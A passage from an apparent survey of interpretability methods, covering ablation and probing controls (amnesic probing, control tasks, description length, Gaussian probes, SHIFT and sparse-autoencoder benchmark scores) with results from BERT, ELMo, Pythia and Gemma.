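Batch normalisation may be the cause. It standardises each feature map and multiplies it by a learned scale, which starts at 1 and is usually much larger than an ordinary weight. ResNet-50 has about 27,000 such scales, roughly 0.1 per cent of its parameters. If the ranking included them, setting them all to zero would have stopped any information about the image from reaching the output, and retraining the other weights could not have restored it. LeNet, an older network that normally has no such scales, did stay above chance.

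Retraining therefore changes what these experiments test. VGG-19's immediate loss of accuracy showed that the original network relied on the silenced filters, even though accuracy later recovered. The recovery shows only that the task doesn't require those filters. When accuracy fails to recover, as in the ResNets, that is evidence that the task does require them, but only if the retraining worked properly.

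### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) asked in *Amnesic Probing* whether BERT uses grammatical information when it predicts words. They removed a property from BERT's final features with INLP, the method of repeated linear probes. They then passed the altered features to BERT's own unchanged word-prediction layer and counted how often it still chose the right word. Barez and colleagues note that the method assumes both that the property is readable from the features and that removing it affects nothing else.

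The test covered two settings, because BERT learns by filling in masked words but researchers usually probe it with every word visible. BERT named about 94 per cent of words correctly when they were visible, a task that is little more than repeating the input, and about 57 per cent when the target word was masked.

The next table gives the results for visible words, with accuracies in percent. The random control removed the same number of directions as INLP. A dependency label gives a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.

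| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine part of speech (45 labels) | 89.50 | 13.22 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech (12 labels) | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
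| Names of people, places and so on | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Phrase starts | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Phrase ends | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Removing coarse part of speech caused the clearest loss, lowering word accuracy from 94.12 to 61.92 per cent, a drop of 32.2 points compared with 4.5 for random removal. Phrase starts gave the clearest negative result. A probe could read them with 85.12 per cent accuracy, yet removing them left word accuracy at 94.21 per cent, slightly above the original 94.00. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT processes phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer uses them at the output. The negative result holds only approximately, because when the target word was masked, accuracy fell by 0.8 points after removing phrase starts and by 1.5 after removing phrase ends.

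The result for dependency labels is much harder to interpret. BERT has 768 features per word, and INLP removed 738 directions. Word accuracy dropped by 87.1 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 81.8. In the masked setting, both removals left accuracy at 4.67 per cent, apparently what the output layer scores with no information about the sentence. When accuracy is this close to the floor, removing any property can hardly lower it further than removing random directions does. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless listed dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction, based on a 5-point difference.

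After coarse part-of-speech information was removed, BERT's errors followed a pattern that general damage would be unlikely to produce. In the masked setting, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent and accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9 to 34.3 per cent. BERT predicted a noun or verb in place of 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the removal, and in place of 3,982 afterwards.

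Some loss was to be expected, however, because a word's part of speech is part of what the model has to predict. A model that correctly predicts "the" has also predicted a determiner, and features that no longer separate determiners from nouns make it harder to choose "the". Researchers can't find data in which part of speech is independent of the word to be predicted. The experiment therefore shows that BERT's output layer depends on these directions to choose among kinds of word, but it can't show that BERT first works out a part of speech and then uses it as a clue.

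Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and let the rest of BERT run unchanged. With visible words, removing coarse part of speech did the most damage in layer 11 of 12, where BERT's accuracy fell by about 41 points. With masked words, the most important layers were the last and those around the third. Later layers could partly recover the erased property, a problem the previous section mentioned. When they erased coarse part of speech of visible words from one of the first seven layers, new probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

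### Why the selectivity control retrains later layers

Random removal can't show whether INLP took out other information along with the property. Elazar and colleagues tested for this with a second control, called selectivity, in which they gave the property back. They assigned each label, such as "noun", its own list of 32 numbers and attached it to the word's altered features. If word accuracy returns, the label is enough to make up for the damage. Otherwise, INLP must have removed something that the label can't replace.

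BERT's original output layer cannot use the labels because it has 768 weights for each word in the vocabulary, one per feature, and none for the 32 extra numbers. The researchers therefore had to add new weights and train the enlarged layer while keeping the encoder frozen. The main experiment did not need this training because the altered features still occupied the original 768 positions.

With the labels restored, accuracy was 97.26 per cent for coarse part of speech, 92.68 for fine part of speech and 73.78 for dependency labels. Full recovery would mean about 97 or 98 per cent, not the original 94.12, because adding labels and training on intact features raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Coarse part of speech therefore recovered fully, fine part of speech fell somewhat short and dependency labels fell far short. When INLP removed dependency labels, it evidently also removed a great deal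 of unrelated information.

Because the output layer has changed, these scores no longer measure what the original network could do. Training also lets the layer adapt to the altered features, which could raise accuracy even without any labels. Separating the two effects would require training the output layer on the altered features alone, which is the refitted-classifier test. The labels' contribution is clear only in an extreme case, the masked setting, where INLP had erased everything along with the dependency labels and restoring the labels raised accuracy from 4.67 to 20.46 per cent.

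### Repeating the experiment with gentler removals

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for dependency labels and both kinds of part of speech. They compared INLP with mean projection and LEACE, which both work from class averages and needed to remove only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. After removal with either of these two methods, new probes on visible words did at most about 3.5 points better than always guessing the most common label.

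The table shows percent word accuracy for visible words. Each random control removed as many directions as the method listed before it. Accuracy with no directions removed was again 94.12%.

| Property removed | INLP | Random control | Mean projection | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
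| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

With INLP, only coarse part of speech still passed the random control. Removing the other two properties did less damage than removing random directions. The random control for fine part of speech changed most from the original study, falling from 56.47 to 4.86 per cent. INLP needed more rounds this time, so the control removed 765 random directions, almost the whole space, instead of 585.

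That control was probably too harsh. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the features in the masked setting. For dependency labels, removing the 738 directions that INLP found reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425. After this removal, the features had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 with the originals (1 means that two vectors point the same way), compared with 0.19 after random removal. INLP's failure to beat the random control therefore doesn't show whether BERT uses dependency labels.

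All three properties passed with mean projection and LEACE, but the random controls for these methods were too mild. In the masked setting, random removal matched to LEACE left a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99, while LEACE left 0.86 to 0.93. The published figures allow a stricter comparison with the random control for INLP on coarse part of speech, which removed 240 directions and left a similarity of 0.83, a larger change than LEACE made for any property. This control lowered masked-word accuracy by 2.7 points, while LEACE lowered it by 8.8 points for dependency labels, 19.4 for fine part of speech and 6.5 for coarse part of speech.

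The conclusion that BERT's output depends on these three properties still holds, and for dependency labels the evidence is now much better than in the original study. However, the sizes of the effects changed considerably. For visible words, removing coarse part of speech cost 32.2 points in the original experiment and 3.9 with LEACE, about as much as removing 240 random directions. The loss for dependency labels shrank from 87.1 to 7.3 points. The order also changed, and fine part of speech now matters most, with a loss of 23.2 points. Elazar and colleagues had declined to rank the properties because INLP removed a different number of directions for each.

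Restoring the labels also worked better after the gentler removals. Accuracy reached 96.6 to 96.8 per cent for all three properties with either method, whereas after INLP it reached only 87.1 per cent for dependency labels. Only these final accuracies are worth comparing, because much of the gain from training must come from repairing the enlarged output layer. Before training, that layer scored between 0.1 and 5.9 per cent in all cases, mainly because the researchers had changed its structure to make room for the labels.

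Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs, although they checked some experiments for stability and found similar results. They did not repeat the tests for names or phrase boundaries, because the original data were unavailable and they expected to learn little from them. They are probably right about phrase boundaries, since INLP did almost no damage there and a gentler method is unlikely to do any. For names, however, INLP caused a drop of 10.9 points, compared with 1.4 for random removal, and a gentler method might shrink that drop as much as it did for coarse part of speech.

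## When a separately trained probe is kept fixed, whose knowledge is measured?

In amnesic probing, BERT's own output layer predicted the words, so a drop in accuracy at least showed something about BERT. Many studies instead ablate features and measure the effect with a probe the researchers trained. If two features are identical, as in the earlier example, two researchers' probes may each rely on a different copy. When both researchers ablate the first copy, one fixed probe's accuracy falls to chance and the other's doesn't change, even though the network is the same. A fixed probe therefore shows which features that probe uses, and the network's later layers may use different ones.

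The probe may also have learned the task during its own training, with little help from the network.

### Random labels as a control

A part-of-speech probe can succeed in two ways. The features may already separate nouns from verbs, so that the probe only has to find the boundary. Or the features may only identify the word, and the probe memorises from its training labels that "dog" is a noun. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorise. They gave each distinct word a random label from the 45 parts of speech, drawn in proportion to their real frequencies, so "dog" might be labelled a conjunction in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word, and it can only guess for words missing from its training data. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity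 as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

They probed the first context-sensitive layer of ELMo, a language network that predates BERT, using about 40,000 training sentences. All figures are percentages.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
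| The same, with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real labels but 21.6 points higher on random ones. Its slight advantage on real labels may therefore come from its own capacity. Its errors also suggest this. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often labelled "Systems" a plural proper noun, although the correct label is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe itself had combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name.

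A small probe isn't always the better choice. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0 per cent and a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3. The larger probe scored 93.0 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. Some of the grammatical information may be nonlinear, but these scores don't show whether the larger probe did better by using that information or by memorising.

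Selectivity is also hard to compare between layers. A linear probe had higher selectivity on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on its first, although accuracy on real labels was slightly lower there, at 96.6 per cent. Selectivity rose because accuracy on the control task fell from 71.2 to 65.2 per cent. Words are apparently harder to identify from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on that layer rely less on word identity. This is plausible, but it doesn't mean that the layer contains more grammar.

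The same numbers are evidence against their claim that only the probe can learn a control task. The probe was equally powerful on both layers, so the six-point difference must come from the features, which supply the word identities needed to learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after testing a method that trains a prompt instead of a classifier and has the language model produce the label. The method reached 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By selectivity, it was the worst method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

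Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes, so the best probe for the control task memorises each word's label and guesses the most common label for unfamiliar words. The control therefore tests for only one shortcut, memorisation, and other data may offer different ones.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when patched into a direct answer. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. One control therefore assigns the same random label to all states at a position, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. AUROC was higher for the real labels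 than for the shuffled ones in all 50 probes, so position alone can't explain those probes' success. The average gap was 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly larger, 0.284, with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Counting what the probe had to learn

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the features and the labels, and a receiver who has only the features. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels, which is lower when the features make the labels easier to predict.

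In the online version, the two agree beforehand on a type of probe and a training procedure. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. For K possible labels and a first block of t₁ labels, the total length is

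L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their features)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. One probe learns the task from the first 100 and then gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9. The message takes 100 bits for the first block and about 137 for the rest, or 237 in total. Another probe is no better than chance until it has seen 500 labels and then does equally well. It needs 576 bits. Their final accuracies are the same, but the second probe had to learn much more from the labels.

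A second version charges for the probe directly. It replaces each weight with a range of plausible values and computes

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | features)]

The first term is the code length needed to describe the probe, measured by how far the learned distribution of weights, β, is from a distribution α agreed on in advance. The second term is the average code length of the labels once the receiver has the probe.

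Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word embeddings, which don't depend on context. The lengths are for the online version, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
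| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

The random labels took more bits to transmit than the real ones at every layer, even at layer 0, where the probe was more accurate on the random labels. Without context, no probe can tell the noun "love" from the verb, but the word's random label never changes. The random task is therefore easier to complete at layer 0, as accuracy correctly shows, even though it takes more learning, as description length shows. Voita and Titov instead treat the layer 0 result as a failure of accuracy.

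The version that counts the probe's complexity in its score also removed unneeded units from the probe. At layer 1, the hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones. This made it unnecessary to choose a probe size by hand, which Hewitt and Liang had to do. The two versions also ranked the layers the same way, and results were stable across ten probe designs.

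Description length still depends on both the features and the probe. It measures how easily a given type of classifier can learn the labels from the features, much as usable information measures how well it can predict them. A short description length makes it less likely that the probe's success comes from its own training rather than from information in the features, but it doesn't show whether the network's later layers use that information.

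### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the probe and replaces the network with one that has random weights. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's trained word embeddings through random context layers, and a linear probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, only 0.3 points below its accuracy on ELMo's trained second layer. Training made a larger difference for grammatical dependencies, where the simplest probe scored 79.9 per cent with random layers, 89.7 with the trained first layer and 84.5 with the trained second layer.

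Random layers score well because they mix each word with its neighbours. Voita and Titov's experiments allow a rough estimate of how much this contributes. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, transmitting the labels took 462 thousand bits using the word embeddings, 294 thousand using a random context layer and 192 thousand using the trained one. Random mixing therefore provided 62 per cent of the trained layer's saving over the embeddings. For labelling whole phrases, the figures were 1,149, 1,081 and 570 thousand bits, so random mixing provided only 12 per cent of the saving. A phrase probe is much more informative about what ELMo's context layers learned than a part-of-speech probe is.

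Both studies kept the trained word embeddings, so their baselines aren't entirely untrained. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared the language model Pythia-1B with a version in which every weight was random. On the same text-classification tasks, probes reached 94 per cent accuracy on the trained model and 84 per cent on the random one. Without the baseline, one could easily credit the whole 94 per cent to training.

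### Ranking units with a probe

Researchers also use probes to find the units that carry a property. They commonly train a linear probe, rank the units by weight size, and check the ranking by measuring the same probe's accuracy on the highest-ranked units. The suppressor and copied-feature examples show why large weights can mislead. Checking the ranking with the probe that produced it adds another problem.

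*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2022) points out that a probe's accuracy on a method's top-ranked units depends on the quality of both the ranking and the probe. Swapping the rankings between two methods can separate these effects. Suppose method A's probe scores 70 per cent with A's ten best units, and method B's probe scores 75 per cent with B's. If A's probe scores 60 per cent with B's units, while B's probe scores 85 per cent with A's, then A has the better ranking, and B's higher original score came from its better probe.

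They separated the quality of the probe from the quality of the ranking by testing each probe with rankings from other methods, and with deliberately bad rankings that put the least relevant units first. A good probe with a bad ranking could sometimes outperform another probe with a supposedly good ranking. They also introduced a method that ranks units without a probe, by computing the average features for each value of the property and measuring how far those averages differ. A probe's weights can't distort this ranking, but it misses units that matter only in combination. They found that the units most informative to a probe were not necessarily the ones the language model used.

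If a researcher searches for the best set of units by adding one at a time and refitting a classifier for each candidate, choosing ten of BERT's 768 units takes 7,635 fits. Keeping one linear probe fixed and setting the units outside each candidate set to zero takes much less computation, but the probe's weights and threshold may not suit the units that remain.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoid both problems with a Gaussian probe. For each value t of the property, the probe models the features as a multivariate normal distribution with mean μₜ and covariance Σₜ. It then classifies by Bayes's rule:

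p(t | h) ∝ p(t) × N(h; μₜ, Σₜ)

To test a subset C of the units, one integrates over every possible value of the others. For a normal distribution, the result is exact:

∫ N(h; μₜ, Σₜ) dh_others = N(h_C; μₜ,C, Σₜ,C)

Scoring a subset of units only requires deleting the other units' entries from the mean and their rows and columns from the covariance, so one fit is enough for any subset.

In the earlier example with the misplaced threshold, a Gaussian probe would delete the second measurement instead of setting it to zero. That would leave one distribution centred on 2 and another on 0, so the probe would put the boundary at 1 and match the refitted linear classifier's accuracy of 84.1 per cent. If there were two nearly identical copies of a feature and the first was missing, the probe would use the second.

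A Gaussian probe gives the same answer as a test with a refitted classifier, without being retrained, because it has already learned to classify from every subset of the features. So whether anyone retrains a classifier after the ablation doesn't reliably show what a test measures. That depends on whether the classifier can adjust to the missing features.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used this probe on BERT and on fastText, an older system of fixed word embeddings, to study grammatical properties such as number and gender in 36 languages. A few units were enough to encode most properties reliably, and fastText concentrated the information in fewer units than BERT did. These results depend on the features being roughly normally distributed. With 768 features, each covariance matrix also has 295,296 distinct entries, so the estimates can be poor for rare properties.

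### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used ablation to change what a probe reads. They trained a linear classifier on features of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender, profession or both, and the training labels did not favour profession, the intended choice.

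Their method, SHIFT, starts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the parts of each layer. It estimates how strongly each latent affects the classifier's output and keeps the most influential ones, 67 in this case. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each of these latents and the words it promoted. They judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession, many because they responded to gendered language, and set them to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same one-sided data.

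The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The original classifier identified profession correctly 61.9 per cent of the time, but its answers matched gender 87.4 per cent of the time. In the worst of the four profession-gender groups, its accuracy on profession was 24.4 per cent. After the ablation, with the classifier unchanged, overall accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 per cent and the match with gender fell to 54.0 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from a classifier that ignores gender.

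Accuracy rises in this test with the classifier fixed, which shows that the classifier had already learned to recognise profession but that its reliance on gender often overrode what it had learned. Retraining the classifier could not have shown this. The test does not show whether Pythia itself relies on gender when it writes about nurses, because the bias came from the data the researchers chose for training the probe.

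Retraining raised accuracy further, to 93.1 per cent, close to the 93.0 per cent of a classifier trained on balanced data. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 76.0 to 89.0 per cent. The fixed classifier had evidently understated how much information about profession survived. The retrained classifier could have gone back to using gender, which still predicted its training labels perfectly, but the match between its predictions and gender fell slightly, to 52.0 per cent. The ablation had presumably made gender harder to use than profession. One would have to train a new probe on gender labels to find out whether the ablation had removed gender completely.

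In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) describe a case where retraining didn't help. They fine-tuned the SAEs on text resembling a few biographies so that the latents would cover this subject better. They also cut SAEs down to an eighth of their latents to see what happens when relevant ones are missing. The table gives percentages on balanced data before and after retraining the classifier.

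| SAEs | Profession, fixed | Profession, retrained | Gender, fixed | Gender, retrained | Worst group, fixed | Worst group, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 93.1 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 93.4 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, cut down | 80.5 | 80.0 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Specialised, cut down | 89.6 | 93.2 | 52.2 | 52.1 | 78.8 | 88.5 |

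With the cut-down general SAEs, the ablation left much of the gender information in place. The retrained classifier kept using that information because doing so did not lower its accuracy on the training data.

For the full SAEs, specialisation improved worst-group performance by 12.5 points with a fixed classifier but by only 0.5 after retraining. Most of its advantage therefore came from leaving features that suited the old classifier. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the figures for the full general SAEs are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, who selected latents by human judgement, while Muhamed and colleagues selected theirs automatically, using gender labels from balanced data.

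### Two scores for sparse autoencoders

SHIFT takes human effort, so *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) adapted it into two automatic scores, which later became part of *SAEBench*. Both assess an SAE by how removing some of its latents affects a fixed probe. If the SAE has separate latents for separate concepts, removing a few should remove one concept and leave the others intact.

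Spurious correlation removal, or SCR, starts with a biased profession probe like the one in SHIFT. A second probe, trained to predict gender, selects the latents to remove. For each latent a, the selection uses

I(a) = (d · P)(a₊ − a₋)

where d is the direction that the latent adds to the features, P is the gender probe's weights, and a₊ and a₋ are the latent's average activity for the two genders. The formula has a simple meaning. When a researcher removes the latent, the difference between the gender probe's average scores for men and women shrinks by exactly I(a). SCR removes the latents with the largest absolute values, then applies the biased profession probe unchanged to balanced data:

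SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before the ablation, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on profession without the bias. With Marks and colleagues' figures, the formula gives 0.86 (26.6/31.1) for the fixed classifier and 1.00 for the retrained one.

Because SCR keeps the probe fixed, even a perfect removal can score badly. Suppose that in the misplaced-threshold example, one measurement responds to profession and the other to gender. As before, a probe trained on data where the two properties always agree outputs "yes" when the sum of the measurements exceeds 2. On balanced data, it identifies profession with 71.1 per cent accuracy, while an unbiased probe reaches 84.1. Setting the gender feature to zero removes gender completely and leaves profession untouched, but the threshold is now too high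 and accuracy is only 73.9 per cent. This gives an SCR score of 0.21, which would rise to 1 if the threshold were moved to 1.

Targeted probe perturbation, or TPP, doesn't need biased data. It trains one probe for each of several related classes, such as five professions, and selects the latents most important to each. Let A_j be the accuracy of the probe for class j and A_ij its accuracy after removal of the latents for class i. The formula in *SAEBench* is

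TPP = mean over i = j of (A_ij − A_j) − mean over i ≠ j of (A_ij − A_j)

If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 points and the other probes' by 2, the score as written is −18 points. But the paper treats high scores as good, so the intended score must have the opposite sign and equal the drop in the matching probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the others'.

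### How reliable the scores are

*SAEBench* reports that SAEs trained on the random version of Pythia-1B scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues reasonably advise against comparing the two, because probes on the random model start with lower accuracy. Even so, the result means that a high TPP score doesn't show that the underlying network learned the concepts.

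Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested both scores more thoroughly and recommends using neither. Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. With 20 latents removed, the setting *SAEBench* uses for its main results, SCR averaged 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.008, and TPP averaged 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.016. By Chanin's formula, two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by about 0.063 on TPP for the difference to be meaningful, which is more than the average TPP score.

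Chanin also scored four SAEs repeatedly during training. The 2024 study found that both scores rose on average during training, and presented this as a sign that the scores worked. In Chanin's experiment, both scores fell for all four SAEs when 500 latents were removed. With ten removed, TPP rose for all four, but SCR still fell for two. In a separate comparison, four similar designs were each trained from three random starting points, and a different design ranked first by ten-latent SCR each time.

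The third test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so Chanin could check how closely each SAE had recovered them. The table gives the rank correlation, across 35 SAEs, between how closely an SAE recovered the directions and each of its scores. The TPP correlation covers only concepts that the SAEs were large enough to represent.

| Latents removed | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
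| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

SCR is informative when few latents are removed, but even then, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions. The misplaced threshold in the example above may partly explain this, since an SAE that separates concepts less cleanly could happen to disturb the threshold less.

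The result also depends on how the researcher trains the probe. Chanin kept the artificial data and the group of SAEs, which included deliberately damaged ones, the same and changed only the number of examples in each probe training step. When that number rose from 16 to 64, the correlation between SCR and the true match fell from 0.79 to 0.54.

Some of Chanin's evidence is weaker. On variants of the artificial data, the correlation for SCR ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, but each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few for a precise estimate. The training experiments used only one language model. The scores also passed one basic check. When Chanin shuffled the directions that an SAE's latents add back to the features, SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004.

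The most reliable alternative in the audit trains new probes on a few latents at a time, across 113 classification tasks. Its scores varied by about 0.2 per cent between seeds. But shuffling the directions left its score at 0.881, because it measures the latents' activity and never uses the directions to change the features.

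## Does a network use what a probe can read?

When a probe succeeds, researchers often conclude both that the features carry the property and that the network relies on it. Control tasks and untrained networks help to check the first conclusion, but the second needs separate evidence. A network can't use a property unless its features carry it in some form, but their carrying it doesn't mean the network uses it. In the copied pair, for example, the second feature predicts the label as well as the first, yet the classifier may ignore it.

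### Properties the task does not need

One way to test whether a network uses every property it encodes is to train it on a task for which a property is useless, then probe for that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy did this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From about 393,000 sentence pairs, they selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so a network could not use tense to choose between the three answers. They trained networks on these pairs and comparison networks on a sample of the same size drawn from all the pairs. They then repeated the procedure with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and again with pairs whose objects were all singular.

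Next, they froze each network and trained a probe to predict the property on sentences in which it varied. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The simplest network in the table adds up word embeddings. The other three read the sentence in both directions, and then one averages its states, one takes the largest values and one keeps the last state. Each cell gives the probe's accuracy in per cent, first for the comparison network and then for the network that had seen only one value of the property.

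| Network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of embeddings | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| Average state | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| Largest values | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| Last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

Holding the property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.8 points on average and by at most 2.6. Even when tense was not useful during training, a probe could still read it from the networks with about 80 per cent accuracy.

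Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the averaging network with random embeddings instead and trained it on the full collection, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, which is still better than guessing. In further tests with random embeddings, the probe's accuracy again depended little on whether the property had varied.

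Nobody knows whether the ordinary inference task requires tense, so the similar scores don't show that the comparison networks made no use of it. Training also puts no pressure on a network to remove a constant property. To study a property that varies, Ravichander and colleagues built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted an irrelevant "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe still detected the "c" well above chance. When they made the network's features smaller, accuracy on the main task stayed about the same but the probe's accuracy fell, which suggests that spare capacity lets irrelevant information survive.

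### Units that help a probe and units that help the network

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared which units contain information about a class with which units the network uses to recognize it. They studied the image networks AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 equal-sized groups by selectivity and by average activity across all images. Selectivity was the difference between a unit's average activity for that class and for other classes. They trained a linear probe on each group to predict the class. They also set each group to zero in the intact network and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's class ranking.

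Probes worked best on the groups of units with extreme selectivity in either direction, including units that responded less to the class than to other things. Yet silencing those less responsive units did not affect how well the network recognized the class. Recognition suffered most when the silenced group was both the most selective for the class and the most active. For bookcases, removing this group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct answer by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. For juncos, a kind of bird, removing any one group from any layer never lowered it by more than 60 places.

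The overlap is only partial, but the ablation method probably exaggerates the mismatch. Units that respond less to bookcases than to other things are already weak on pictures of bookcases, so setting them to zero changes little. Hayne and colleagues averaged the damage only over images of the chosen class, so they would miss any role these units play in stopping the network from calling a cupboard a bookcase. Very active units are furthest from zero, so zero ablation disturbs them the most. A fairer comparison would replace each group's activity with its average and also count false alarms.

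### A truth probe in Gemma

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) for a probe that reads whether a statement is true. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and let it reply "True" or "False". The probe was a single direction in layer 20 that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

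They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents to break down the activations, and ranked the latents in two ways:

- Probe ranking: |w · dᵢ|
- Model ranking: the average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|, where M = logit(True) − logit(False)

Here w is the probe's direction, dᵢ is the direction that latent i adds to the activations, and fᵢ is the latent's activity. The first score measures how closely a latent's direction lines up with the probe's. The second measures how much the model's preference between the two answers changes when the latent's activity changes slightly. The two lists shared only 2 of their top 16 latents and 22 of their top 200, though this was more than the 0.02 and 2.4 or so expected by chance.

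To ablate a latent, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted fᵢdᵢ from the activations and let the model continue. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13.0 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 26.9 per cent. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6.1 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1.0 per cent. All the answers were still either "True" or "False", so the ablations had not simply broken the model. Removing the probe-only latents had much more effect on the probe, shifting its score by a relative 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared latents.

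Another comparison used 16 latents per set and averaged results over five runs. A learned mask selected one of the sets, choosing latents that together reproduced the probe's score and taking into account how active each latent was.

| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
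| Highest on the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest on the model ranking | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

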